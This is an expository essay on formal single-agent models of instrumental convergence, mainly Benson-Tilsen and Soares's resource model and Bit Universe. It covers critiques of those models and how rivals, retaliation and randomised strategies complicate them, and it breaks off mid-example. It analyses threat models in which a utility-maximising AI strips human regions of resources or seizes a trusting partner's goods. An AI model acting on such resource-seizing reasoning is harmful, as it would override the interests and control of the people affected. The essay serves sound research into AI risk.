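# Competition for resources in single-agent models of utility maximisation, and the limits of general-purpose prediction

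## What does a model of one agent gathering resources assume and prove?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. Gathering resources is a standard example, since energy, matter, money and computing power are useful both for curing a disease and for making paperclips. The thesis comes up mostly in research on the risks of artificial intelligence, because people depend on resources that a powerful AI system could put to other uses.

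Several researchers have tried to express the thesis mathematically. The best-known attempt that deals directly with resources is a *single-agent model*, which has one decision-maker and treats everything else, including any people or rival machines, as surroundings that respond to the agent's actions by fixed rules. Competition for resources usually takes at least two parties, so readers may reasonably ask what they can learn about it from a model with only one agent. Much of the answer depends on how that agent predicts the results of its own actions.

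### Some decision theory and game theory

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, and its *environment* is whatever responds to them. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth nothing has an expected utility of 3. Economists and AI theorists usually model a rational agent as one that picks the option with the highest expected utility. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this is a substantive assumption about how the agent reasons, though it leaves the agent's final goals completely open.

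A *policy*, or *strategy*, is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history it may observe. A policy can be short enough to write on one line, like a thermostat's, or long enough to cover every possible game of chess. It may also give probabilities instead of a definite action, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock will lose to anyone who notices, but a player who picks each move at random, with equal probability, has no pattern for opponents to exploit.

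A *prior* is the set of probabilities that, before observing anything, an agent assigns to the environments it might be in. As the agent makes observations, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the environments that made those observations likely.

When two agents affect each other, the best choice for one may depend on what the other does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous example of an equilibrium where every agent would prefer another outcome. Suppose that agents A and B draw on the same supply of a resource, and each must either hold back or grab. The first number in each cell is A's utility and the second is B's.

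| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A grabs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by holding back. If B grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by grabbing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, though they would have had 3 each if both had held back. Both grabbing is the only Nash equilibrium. A single-agent model has no B with its own choices and payoffs, only A and an environment whose rules determine what happens after A acts.

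### The verbal argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is acquiring resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short talk based on the paper, applies the idea to a chess-playing robot. Space, time, free energy and matter all help the robot play more or better chess, as they help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

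Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named instrumental convergence and extended the argument about resources. With mature technology, a single self-reproducing space probe could begin colonising a large part of the universe, so acquiring each additional star would take almost no extra effort. Even an agent whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the surplus, for example to build computers that work out better plans for the planet or to strengthen its defences. Bostrom's main case, however, is a superintelligence without serious rivals. Agents competing with others of similar power may not gain enough from expansion to justify the resources it uses, and Bostrom added that uncertainty about such rivals complicates the analysis in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

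The critics' arguments were also verbal. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, held that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built the resource model to provide a setting definite enough to check such claims.

### Building the resource model

The universe consists of *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state sᵢ, drawn from a finite set Sᵢ of possible states, and the agent picks an action aᵢ for that region from a finite set Aᵢ. A transition function gives the region's next state:

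Tᵢ : Aᵢ × Sᵢ → Sᵢ

The function returns exactly one state, so the result is never random. Its only inputs are the agent's action in region *i* and that region's state, so one region never directly changes another.

Regions affect each other through the agent's resources. At time *t* the agent holds a pool Rₜ. It divides some or all of the pool among the regions, without giving the same unit to two of them, and the share a region receives determines which of the actions in Aᵢ the agent can take there. One action, HALT, is always available and needs no resources. After the agent acts, each region hands back a set of resources, which may be smaller or larger than the share that went in. The next pool is then

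Rₜ₊₁ = (whatever the agent left unallocated) ∪ (whatever the regions returned)

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "resources" very broadly. A technology can be a resource that unlocks certain actions, such as turning ore into steel. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent's actions in a distant region no effect until it has acquired and spent the resources that stand for a working spacecraft.

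A *feasible strategy* is a list of actions and allocations, one entry for each time step, that respects all these rules and ends with HALT in every region. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region, and only the final state counts:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The model then describes the agent only as maximising U over the set of feasible strategies. If several strategies tie for the highest value of U, the model does not specify which one the agent chooses.

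This decision problem is much simpler than the concepts above allow. The agent needs no prior, because it knows every transition function exactly. Each strategy leads to one final state, so expected utility is just utility. A strategy is a fixed list of actions, whereas a policy in general reacts to what the agent observes. The agent loses nothing by fixing its actions in advance, because it can predict everything it would observe.

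### Lunches and theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a few terms to ask precisely whether such an agent will take resources from a region whose condition makes no difference to its goals.

- The agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that every state of the region has the same utility.
- An action in a region is *null* if the region returns nothing beyond the share that the agent put in. A non-null action brings in something new.
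- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least what it used and at least one action is non-null.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

The paper's example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. This example is looser than the definition, which requires every step to return what it used. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it draws only on resources that the plan leaves unused.

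Theorem 1 concerns what an optimal agent might do. Let *b* be an optimal strategy and *c* a cheap lunch in region *i* that is compatible with *b*. If Uᵢ is constant, then some optimal strategy has a non-null action in region *i*. Replacing *b*'s actions in region *i* with *c* changes nothing elsewhere, and the region's own state is worth the same as before because Uᵢ is constant, so total utility is unchanged. Since a free lunch is compatible with every strategy, an agent indifferent to the region can always take one there without losing utility.

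Not losing by something is a weak reason to do it, and Theorem 2 gives the stronger result. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose there is a plan *b* for those other regions with

U(b) > u

and a compatible cheap lunch *c* in region *i* that supplies the extra resources *b* needs. If Uᵢ is constant, every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region *i*.

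The proof compares two kinds of strategy. A strategy that combines the lunch *c* with the plan *b* has a total utility of U(b) + uᵢ, where uᵢ is the constant utility of region *i*. The other kind is any strategy *e* that performs only null actions in region *i*. Those actions bring in nothing new, so the agent could carry out the rest of *e* while leaving the resources it sent to region *i* unallocated. The rest of *e* therefore uses no help from region *i*, and its utility is at most *u*. The total for *e* is then at most u + uᵢ, which is less than U(b) + uᵢ, so no strategy that takes nothing from region *i* is optimal.

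Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about region *i*, in the sense that Uᵢ varies with the region's state. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in utility between the best and the worst state of the region. If

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy again has a non-null action in region *i*. The most that the agent can lose by spoiling the region is Δuᵢ, and here it gains more than that elsewhere.

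All of this rests on the principle that extra resources never hurt, because an agent can leave them unused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, sets out when the principle holds. Suppose the set of policies open to an agent grows from Π₁ to a larger set Π₂ that contains it. Then the best value attainable in Π₂ is at least as high as in Π₁, provided that the environment, the objective and the history stay fixed and the old options take no more resources to use than before. The paper adds that acquiring resources may violate these conditions, since it can use up time or provoke responses that make the new resources worth less. The resource model meets the conditions by construction, because a region's next state never depends on the size of the agent's pool or on what the agent does elsewhere.

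Theorems 2 and 3 also prove less than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". They guarantee only at least one non-null action, which could mean taking a single unit and leaving the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example to show an agent taking everything.

### The Bit Universe, with numbers

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. An X is a disordered bit that the agent can no longer use. At each time step, the agent may burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It may also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip a bit there between 0 and 1. Each region has a weight, and the agent's utility is the sum over all regions of the number of 1s times the region's weight.

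One example has two regions of three bits each. Region *h* starts as 101 and region *g* as 000. The agent starts with no energy. Region *g* has weight 1 and region *h* has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to *h*.

| Step | In region *h* | In region *g* | *h* afterwards | *g* afterwards | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 101 | 000 | 0 |
| 1 | burn first bit | nothing | X01 | 000 | 1 |
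| 2 | burn second bit | flip first bit | XX1 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | burn third bit | flip second bit | XXX | 110 | 1 |
| 4 | nothing | flip third bit | XXX | 111 | 0 |

The agent ends with a utility of 3. If it had stayed out of *h*, it would have had to burn one of the bits in *g* to get the energy to flip another, and it could have ended with at most a single 1, for a utility of 1. In the notation of Theorem 2, *u* is 1 and U(b) is 3. Burning bits in *h* is a free lunch because it needs no energy, so the theorem implies that every optimal strategy takes something from *h*, and in this case every optimal strategy takes all of it.

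Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove in general that if the regions outside *h* contain at least *m* zeros, an agent indifferent to *h* burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one. It may leave one bit when doing so ties with burning them all. For example, with a fourth 0 outside *h*, the agent could burn two bits of *h* and one of the outside zeros, use the energy to flip the other three zeros, and do just as well.

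Now the agent also cares about *h*. Only the weight of *h* changes, so the starting position is the same and *g* still has weight 1.

| Weight of *h* | Best final *h* | Best final *g* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | XXX | 111 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| 0.6 | 1X1 | two 1s and an X | 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 |
| 2 | 111 | one 1 and two Xs | 6 + 1 = 7 |

At a weight of 0.4, the agent strips *h* as thoroughly as if it were indifferent. At 0.6, it keeps the two 1s and burns only the 0. At 2, it burns nothing in *h* and instead burns some of *g* to get the resources to turn the 0 in *h* into a 1. Theorem 3 guarantees a non-null action in *h* when 3 is greater than 1 plus three times the weight, which holds for any weight below two thirds. But the agent still burns the 0 for any weight below 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

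Which bits the agent burns depends on their current values as well as the weights of their regions. In an example from the paper, a bit *x* is 1 in a region of low weight, a bit *z* is 0 in a region of middling weight, and a bit *y* is 0 in a region of high weight. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the agent does best to burn *z* and set *y* to 1, for a utility of 4. Burning *x* to set *y* to 1 would give it a utility of only 3. The agent burns *z* even though it cares more about *z*'s region than *x*'s, because *z* is 0 and adds nothing to its utility.

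Suppose that people live in region *h* and want it to stay at 101. It does not stay at 101 in any of the three cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent does not leave region *h* alone, whatever its values are, and that what it does there is unlikely to suit the inhabitants, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. This is a little too strong even for the Bit Universe, since the agent would not have touched *h* if the region had started at 111 with a weight of 2. The conclusion needs the further premise, which the theorems do not supply, that the agent's ideal state for the region differs from the inhabitants'.

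The model does better against Tipler. An agent that can harvest the asteroid belt can harvest the Earth as well, even if there is far more energy in space. To argue that it would leave the Earth alone, one has to show that taking the Earth's resources would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this hard to believe, because a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, around 10⁸ joules in energy-rich biomass. These figures cover only the yield. The resources used depend on what the agent has to do to get the energy, including how it deals with anyone who objects.

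A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online explanation of the paper, objected to talk of "proving" instrumental convergence because it is a claim about the world. The commenter argued that mathematics can only provide toy models in which something like it happens. Someone must then find out how sensitive the result is to the details and how relevant the model is. The commenter did expect the effect to appear in a wide class of toy models, and thought this mattered for the real world.

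### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against reading too much into the model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Thorstad says that arguments for AI catastrophe need the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Theorems 1 and 2 concern agents that are indifferent to a region, and Thorstad finds them plausible but unsurprising. Thorstad, for example, cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds some every morning. Theorem 3 covers agents that do care about a region, but it establishes only that they are willing to make trade-offs, and nearly everyone moves resources from one place to another when the benefit is large enough. The alarming claim is that an agent would make trade-offs so lopsided that they disempower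 humanity. Thorstad argues that Benson-Tilsen and Soares shift the premise by presenting a result about trade-offs as support for a claim about the pursuit of power.

The formal statements support this. One non-null action falls far short of catastrophe, and the agent with a weight of 0.6 takes one bit and leaves two alone. Thorstad's example of someone who would find more money useful but still would not rob a bank fits the model as an agent with a large Δuᵢ. In their defence, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the theorems mathematically easy and say that the model is not meant to be surprising. They were arguing against the opinion that a powerful agent with no interest in people would ignore them, and Theorem 2 is enough to answer that opinion.

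Thorstad also thinks designers could fix the problem fairly easily. Moral philosophers and decision theorists have long worried about objectionable trade-offs and have developed ways to block them, such as bounded utility functions, risk aversion, extra priority for the worst off, and absolute constraints on action. The first two would change nothing in the resource model as it stands, because all its sets are finite, so the agent's utility is already bounded, and its transitions involve no chance, so there is no risk to avoid. Priority for the worst-off regions would change the trade-offs, and so would constraints. Thorstad suggests, for example, having the agent estimate the probability that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and discard acts that score below some threshold. In the model, this would remove strategies from the feasible set, and it would work if the estimates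 were accurate. The theorems don't establish whether an agent could make accurate estimates about plans that no human has ever considered.

A related complaint is that the model leaves out the people who build the agent. Someone has to choose the weight of the human region, and Thorstad sees no reason why designers would choose a low one. With a high weight, the agent moves resources into the human region from others, as the last row of the table shows. But a high weight may not give the inhabitants what they need, because in that row the agent uses the added resources to turn their 101 into 111. Designers therefore have to get both the function Uₕ and its weight right. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say much the same. They list two options, which are to avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function, or to choose a function that gives the agent the right incentives in the regions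 where people live. They assume that the second is difficult, and Thorstad is right that they do not argue for this in the paper.

Thorstad's remaining objections concern the agent's mind. The first, which Thorstad calls the wise fool problem, is that the agent is supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so. The second concerns amorality. Existing AI systems already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so Thorstad wants an argument for assuming that a much more capable system would lack moral understanding, or would have it and remain unmoved. A defender can answer that "Maximise U over the feasible strategies" describes the choice that any amount of sophisticated reasoning would reach if it served U, not how the agent thinks. Knowing that an act is wrong does not lower its utility unless U gives that fact some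 weight. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals can be, supports this answer. But the possibility of an agent with bad goals does not make one probable, so the thesis does not meet Thorstad's demand for an argument that real systems will have such goals.

Thorstad's restatement of the model differs from the original. It sums utility over all time steps, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares count only the final state, and it lets the agent draw energy only from 1s. Its version of Theorem 2 also requires higher utility outside the region while holding the agent's actions there fixed, which is impossible. None of the objections depends on these details. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad focuses on a different family of theorems and leaves the case against this model to a longer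 version.

Tarsney has a different worry, that the resource model depends on too much structure to give more than limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. It assumes a universe cut into regions, with particular rules for how each evolves and how resources turn into more resources. Tarsney's own results don't use regions. They compare options by the *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that each leaves open. If one option leaves open every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. All-purpose resources such as money or energy might extend an agent's range in this way, though Tarsney grants that this takes much idealisation. In real choices, each option nearly always closes off some lotteries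 that the other leaves open.

### The agent's powers and its place in the world

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge limits in how their model treats the agent's computing ability and its position relative to its universe. To maximise utility exactly, the agent must know the laws of its universe and search through every feasible strategy. They describe this as more or less omniscience, which no real system has. They expect that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would strip a region of resources if it could figure out how, but the model can't be used to predict when a given limited system would figure it out. A model of limited agents might also reveal further convergent goals that an omniscient agent has no use for, such as acquiring computing power or working out difficult logical truths.

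The model also places the agent outside the regions it acts on, so nothing that happens in the universe can damage it, and self-preservation, another of Omohundro's drives, has no natural place. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing death by stipulating that the agent's actions stop having any effect when certain regions enter certain states. They suggest representing computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it obtains the right resources. They call these solutions somewhat ad hoc and would prefer an agent that is part of its own environment. The division into regions is also a convenience, since physical space has no such boundaries. And they concede that the model can handle other agents only if the one agent has general-purpose methods for predicting what its actions will lead to in a region, whether or not anyone else is there.

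## How can such a model contain other agents?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares were partly answering people who expected powerful AI systems to get on well with others. Waser and Hall, for example, had argued that such systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are so useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent trades only as long as trade brings in more resources than taking them by force or other means. They think trade may well be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

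In the model, trading partners are only regions that respond to the agent's actions. The agent compares what it gets by offering goods with what it gets by seizing them, and the comparison works the same way whether people, machines or chemical reactions produce the result. The model therefore needs *general-purpose prediction*, the assumption that the agent forecasts the results of its actions by the same method whether or not other agents help to produce them. Putting a second agent into the model by hand is the easiest way to see how much this assumes.

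### Absorbing a rival into the environment

Suppose that region *i* contains a rival, which picks its own action bᵢ from a set Bᵢ at each time step. The region's next state now depends on both actions, so it needs a joint transition function:

Jᵢ : Aᵢ × Bᵢ × Sᵢ → Sᵢ

Next, fix the rival's policy as a rule βᵢ that gives its action in every state of the region. Anyone who knows Jᵢ and βᵢ can work out what follows from each of the agent's actions:

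Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ) = Jᵢ(aᵢ, βᵢ(sᵢ), sᵢ)

The rival no longer appears on the left-hand side, so Tᵢ takes only an action and a state and returns a state, as the resource model requires. The same substitution works for the resources that the region returns. The theorems then apply to a region that contains a rival.

For example, in a Bit Universe with region *h* at 101 and region *g* at 000, an agent that cares only about *g* burns all three bits in *h* when alone and reaches a utility of 3. Suppose *h* also contains a scavenger that moves just after the agent at each step, burns the leftmost usable bit and keeps the energy. If the agent burns the third bit, the scavenger burns the first, the agent burns the second, and nothing is left. The agent gets two units of energy from *h* instead of three, and its best possible utility falls to 2. This is still more than the 1 it could get by staying out of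 *h*, so by Theorem 2 every optimal strategy takes something from *h*. The agent's calculation would be the same if there were no scavenger and the bits simply decayed from the left.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a more general version. A *Markov decision process* is the standard single-agent model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. In such a process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. If all the other agents follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state, the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process with the transition probabilities

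T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b β(b | s) · J(s′ | s, a, b)

Here *b* runs over every combination of moves the others might make, and the formula weights each combination by its probability. The best policy in this process is the agent's best response to the others. The construction still works if the others have a finite memory, because the state can include that memory. If the agent can't observe the memory's contents, it has to infer them from what the others do.

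The resource model's transitions are deterministic, so they can include the behaviour of a rival that always does the same thing in the same state, but not of one that randomises.

A player's strategy may also depend on everything the player has seen so far. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) combine a game with all the other players' strategies into a player's *subjective environment*. They show that this environment does not depend on the player's own strategy. The probability of the player's next observation, given its history and latest action, is the probability of the history, action and observation together, divided by the probability of the history and action alone. The probabilities with which the player chose its own actions are the same factors in the numerator and denominator, so they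 cancel, leaving only the rules of the game and the other players' strategies.

Researchers also use absorption for practical purposes. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) studies attacks on AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. It assumes that the victim's policy is fixed, as it is when a developer deploys a trained model without further learning, which might happen with autonomous vehicles. The two-player game between attacker and victim then reduces to a Markov decision process for the attacker alone. But even an attacker that knows the rules of the game does not know the transition probabilities of this process, because they depend on the victim's policy, which the attacker cannot inspect.

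### Knowing or learning the rival's policy

If the transition function includes a rival and the agent knows that function exactly, the agent in effect knows the rival's whole policy, including what the rival would do in situations that have never come up.

A real agent would have to learn much of this. Garrido-Merchán classifies opponents by how hard this makes the problem. If the opponents' policies are fixed and known, the agent has an ordinary single-agent problem. If the policies are fixed but unknown, the agent can assign probabilities to possible policies and update them as it watches the opponents. If the opponents are also learning, the transition probabilities change over time and the problem no longer reduces to a Markov decision process.

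Research on *regret* shows more exactly which rivals an agent can learn about. A learner's regret is the gap between what it got and what it could have got from the best alternative in some set. The usual definition assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way if the learner had chosen the alternative. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather prediction, where this assumption makes sense because forecasts don't affect the weather, with competition in the stock market, where other traders may react. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) points out that against a rival that reacts, the usual definition describes a peculiar situation in which the rival responds to the moves the learner really made while the learner secretly plays different ones.

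The same paper introduces *policy regret*, which compares the learner's result with what the alternative would have earned if the rival had reacted to it. No learning algorithm of the kind studied there can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round may never shrink. For example, a rival might punish the learner in every later round for its opening move, and by the time the learner finds out, it can no longer change that move.

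The learner's prospects improve if its rival has bounded memory. For a learner choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of options against such a rival, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* derives a policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is 10% after a thousand rounds and 1% after a million.

In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) achieves slower growth in regret, of order √T up to logarithmic factors, in a richer setting where the learner sees only part of the state. The rival may respond to the learner's policies from the last *m* episodes. The algorithm keeps the same policy for several episodes, but abandons it early if the data contradict the model behind it. After *m* episodes with the same policy, the rival's response stabilises, so the learner can again treat the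 rival as part of a fixed environment.

Arora also has to assume that the learner's observations are informative enough and that the rival's response varies smoothly with the learner's policy. Smoothness excludes a rival that goes to war as soon as the learner's probability of grabbing passes one half. Threats often have thresholds like this, and capable rivals may have long memories, so these guarantees are least likely to cover the rivals that matter most in a conflict over resources.

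### Responding to actions, or to the plan behind them

Absorption also assumes that the other players respond only to what the agent visibly does, not to its policy. The cancellation in the subjective environment relies on this assumption, because if the other players choose their policies in response to the agent's policy, changing the agent's policy also changes the environment.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. This experiment would probably favour careful driving, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once careful cars are common and people know they rarely take risks,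 drivers may cut them off more often, making journeys much longer than in the experiment. The paper cites reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars.

They represent such cases with transitions and rewards that depend directly on the agent's policy, as well as on the action it takes. Their name for these environments comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box alone. In their version, an agent that takes only the opaque box with probability *p* finds it full with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. For any given policy, taking both boxes on the day yields 5 more than taking one. The expected reward of the policy as a whole, however, is

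p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the agent never takes both. An agent that treated the contents of the box as fixed surroundings would take both boxes and end up with 5 instead of 10.

The resource model can include a rival that reacts to an announced plan, because announcing the plan is an action that the state can record. It cannot represent a rival that studies the agent's source code and can respond even if the agent takes no action, because Tᵢ depends only on the agent's current action in the region and the region's state. Bell and colleagues think that most real situations only partly involve this second kind of response, and that most of a self-driving car's environment responds only to the car's actions.

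### When a rival can pass for part of the environment

These assumptions are most reasonable for rivals that are much weaker, much slower or bound by rules. A customs system that applies published tariffs has a policy anyone can look up, and it charges the same whatever the importer plans to do next. If a legislature needs months to change a law, its laws are practically fixed for an agent that can carry out its plan in an afternoon.

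The agent may not need to predict the individual moves of a much weaker rival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that someone playing chess against a far stronger program can't predict its next move but can be very confident about how the game will end. The program could predict the result just as confidently without knowing which losing moves its opponent will choose. The resource model requires an exact transition function, but the agent's utility depends only on final states, so mistakes about a rival's moves are harmless if every move leads to the same final state.

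All of this becomes doubtful if the rival is about as capable as the agent. It may learn as fast as the agent, work out the agent's plan before the agent acts, and choose its own policy accordingly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that reflective oracles, a framework for agents that reason about environments containing other powerful reasoners, might help to extend their model to this case.

The resource model also requires each region to evolve separately. A rival inside region *i* can react only to that region's state and to what the agent does there, and it can't follow the agent out of the region. The proofs depend on this assumption, which is easy to overlook.

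### Retaliation in another region

The proof of Theorem 1 replaces a strategy's actions in region *i* with a cheap lunch there, and by Lemma 1 an indifferent agent loses no utility from the change. In the lemma's proof, Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that the agent's actions outside region *i* are the same as before, so the final state there is the same too. This follows only because events in region *i* cannot change the state of another region.

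This step fails if a rival retaliates elsewhere. For example, let *g* start at 111 with weight 1 and *h* at 101 with weight 0. If the agent does nothing, its utility is 3. Burning a bit in *h* is a free lunch, so by Lemma 1 the agent could burn one and still have 3. But if the owner of *h* responds by burning a bit in *g*, then *g* ends as X11 and the agent's utility is 2. The agent has gained a unit of energy, but no amount of energy can turn an X back into a 1. Every optimal strategy now leaves *h* alone, so Theorem 1 fails along with the lemma.

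Retaliation can also make the new strategy impossible to carry out. The proof shows, time step by time step, that the agent always has at least the resources it would have had under the old strategy. This assumes that the other regions return the same resources as before. If the rival destroys a solar farm in one of those regions, the agent may not have enough energy for the rest of its plan.

Theorem 2 has the same weakness. With *g* at 000 again, suppose that the owner of *h* destroys the whole of *g* as soon as the agent takes anything. The agent now gets nothing by taking, instead of 3, and still gets 1 by staying out, so it stays out. One can repair the theorem by subtracting the damage. Let *L* be the most utility that retaliation could cost the agent outside region *i*, and suppose that the agent can still carry out its plan *b* for the other regions. Then every optimal strategy takes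 something from region *i* if

U(b) − L > u

where *u*, as before, is the best the agent can do elsewhere without the region's resources. How much this condition demands depends on the rival's strength. Against people who can do almost nothing to the agent, *L* is close to zero and the original theorem is nearly right. Against a rival that can destroy most of what the agent values, the condition may be impossible to meet.

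Two changes might fit retaliation into the model without altering its form. The first is to merge *g* and *h* into one region, so that the rival's reprisals happen within a single transition function. Because the agent cares about *g*, it isn't indifferent to the merged region, and Theorems 1 and 2 don't apply. Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the merged region, but only if its gain in the remaining regions is greater than the whole difference between the merged region's best and worst states. The second change is to treat peace as a resource, which the broad definition of "resources" seems to allow, and to stipulate that taking anything from *h* uses it up. The seizure is then no longer a cheap lunch, because a cheap lunch returns at least what it used. With either change, the theorems remain true but no longer show that the agent takes anything from *h*.

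Retaliation inside region *i* doesn't cause this problem, because Tᵢ and the resources that the region returns already account for it. If the inhabitants would burn their crops before the agent could take them, the agent would gain no resources by trying.

### Raiding and guarding

A rival can also make itself hard to predict. For example, a raider might choose one of two stores to raid while a guard chooses one to protect, with neither seeing the other's choice beforehand. One store holds 3 units and the other holds 1. The raider takes everything from an unguarded store and nothing from a guarded one. The table shows the raider's haul, which is also the guard's loss.

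| | Guard protects the rich store | Guard protects the poor store |
|---|---|---|
| Raider goes to the rich store | 0 | 3 |
| Raider goes to the poor store | 1 | 0 |

If the raider knows where the guard will be, it goes to the other store. It gets 1 if the guard is at the rich store and 3 if the guard is at the poor one. Absorption works perfectly here, since the guard only determines which store is locked.

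A guard that expects the raider to predict it can do better by choosing at random. Suppose that it protects the rich store with probability *q*. Raiding the rich store then brings in 3(1 − q) on average and raiding the poor store brings in *q*. If one of these is higher, the raider will choose it, so the guard keeps the haul as low as possible by making them equal:

3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4

The raider can do the same calculation. If it raids the rich store with probability *p*, its expected haul is 1 − *p* when the guard protects the rich store and 3*p* when the guard protects the poor one. These are equal when *p* is 1/4. In the Nash equilibrium, therefore, the guard protects the rich store three quarters of the time and the raider goes there only a quarter of the time. The raider's expected haul is 3/4, and it gets nothing in three raids out of eight.

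The same game appears in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer on game theory first published in 1954 by RAND, an American research organisation. An attacker and a defender contest two installations, worth 3 units and 1 unit. The defender should defend the more valuable installation at odds of 3 to 1, and the attacker should attack the less valuable one at the same odds. On average, 3¼ of the 4 units survive.

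If the guard always protected the rich store, it would lose the poor one every time, for a loss of 1. Choosing at random reduces its average loss to 3/4. The guard doesn't have to hide its policy. *The Compleat Strategyst* advises that a player can let the enemy know its odds and its past moves, provided that each new choice stays secret. Leaving the choice to chance keeps it secret, because the player doesn't know it in advance either. So a raider with a perfect model of the guard's policy would still get only 3/4. The agent in the resource model predicts more than a policy, because it knows the exact state that follows each of its actions.

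One could make the model probabilistic and include the guard's odds in the transition probabilities. This gives the right expected haul but doesn't explain the raider's behaviour. When the guard is at the rich store with probability 3/4, both stores are worth 3/4 to the raider, so every policy is optimal, including going to the rich store every time. But a guard that noticed this habit would stay at the rich store, and the raider would get nothing. The raider has to go to the rich store a quarter of the time so that the guard has no reason to change its odds. A model that fixes the guard's policy in advance leaves out this reason for the raider's behaviour.

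The guard also links the two stores, because it cannot be at both at once. Treating them as regions that evolve separately would leave out this link, which is the main fact about them.

Some contests don't call for randomness because they have a *saddle point*, a pair of definite choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Either side can then announce its choice without losing anything, and it is reasonable to model the rival as a fixed policy. According to *The Compleat Strategyst*, only about one in ten games has a saddle point when each side has four options and the payoffs are random numbers.

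### An option that makes the agent worse off

Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on the principle that extra resources never make an agent worse off. But a rival may respond to what an agent could do with a resource, even if the agent leaves it unused.

In another example, a rival decides whether to trust the agent or arm itself. If it arms, the two have no dealings and each gets 1. If it trusts the agent, the agent either trades or seizes the rival's goods.

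| Rival's choice | Agent's choice | Agent gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | none | 1 | 1 |
| Trusts | trades | 2 | 2 |
| Trusts | seizes | 3 | 0 |

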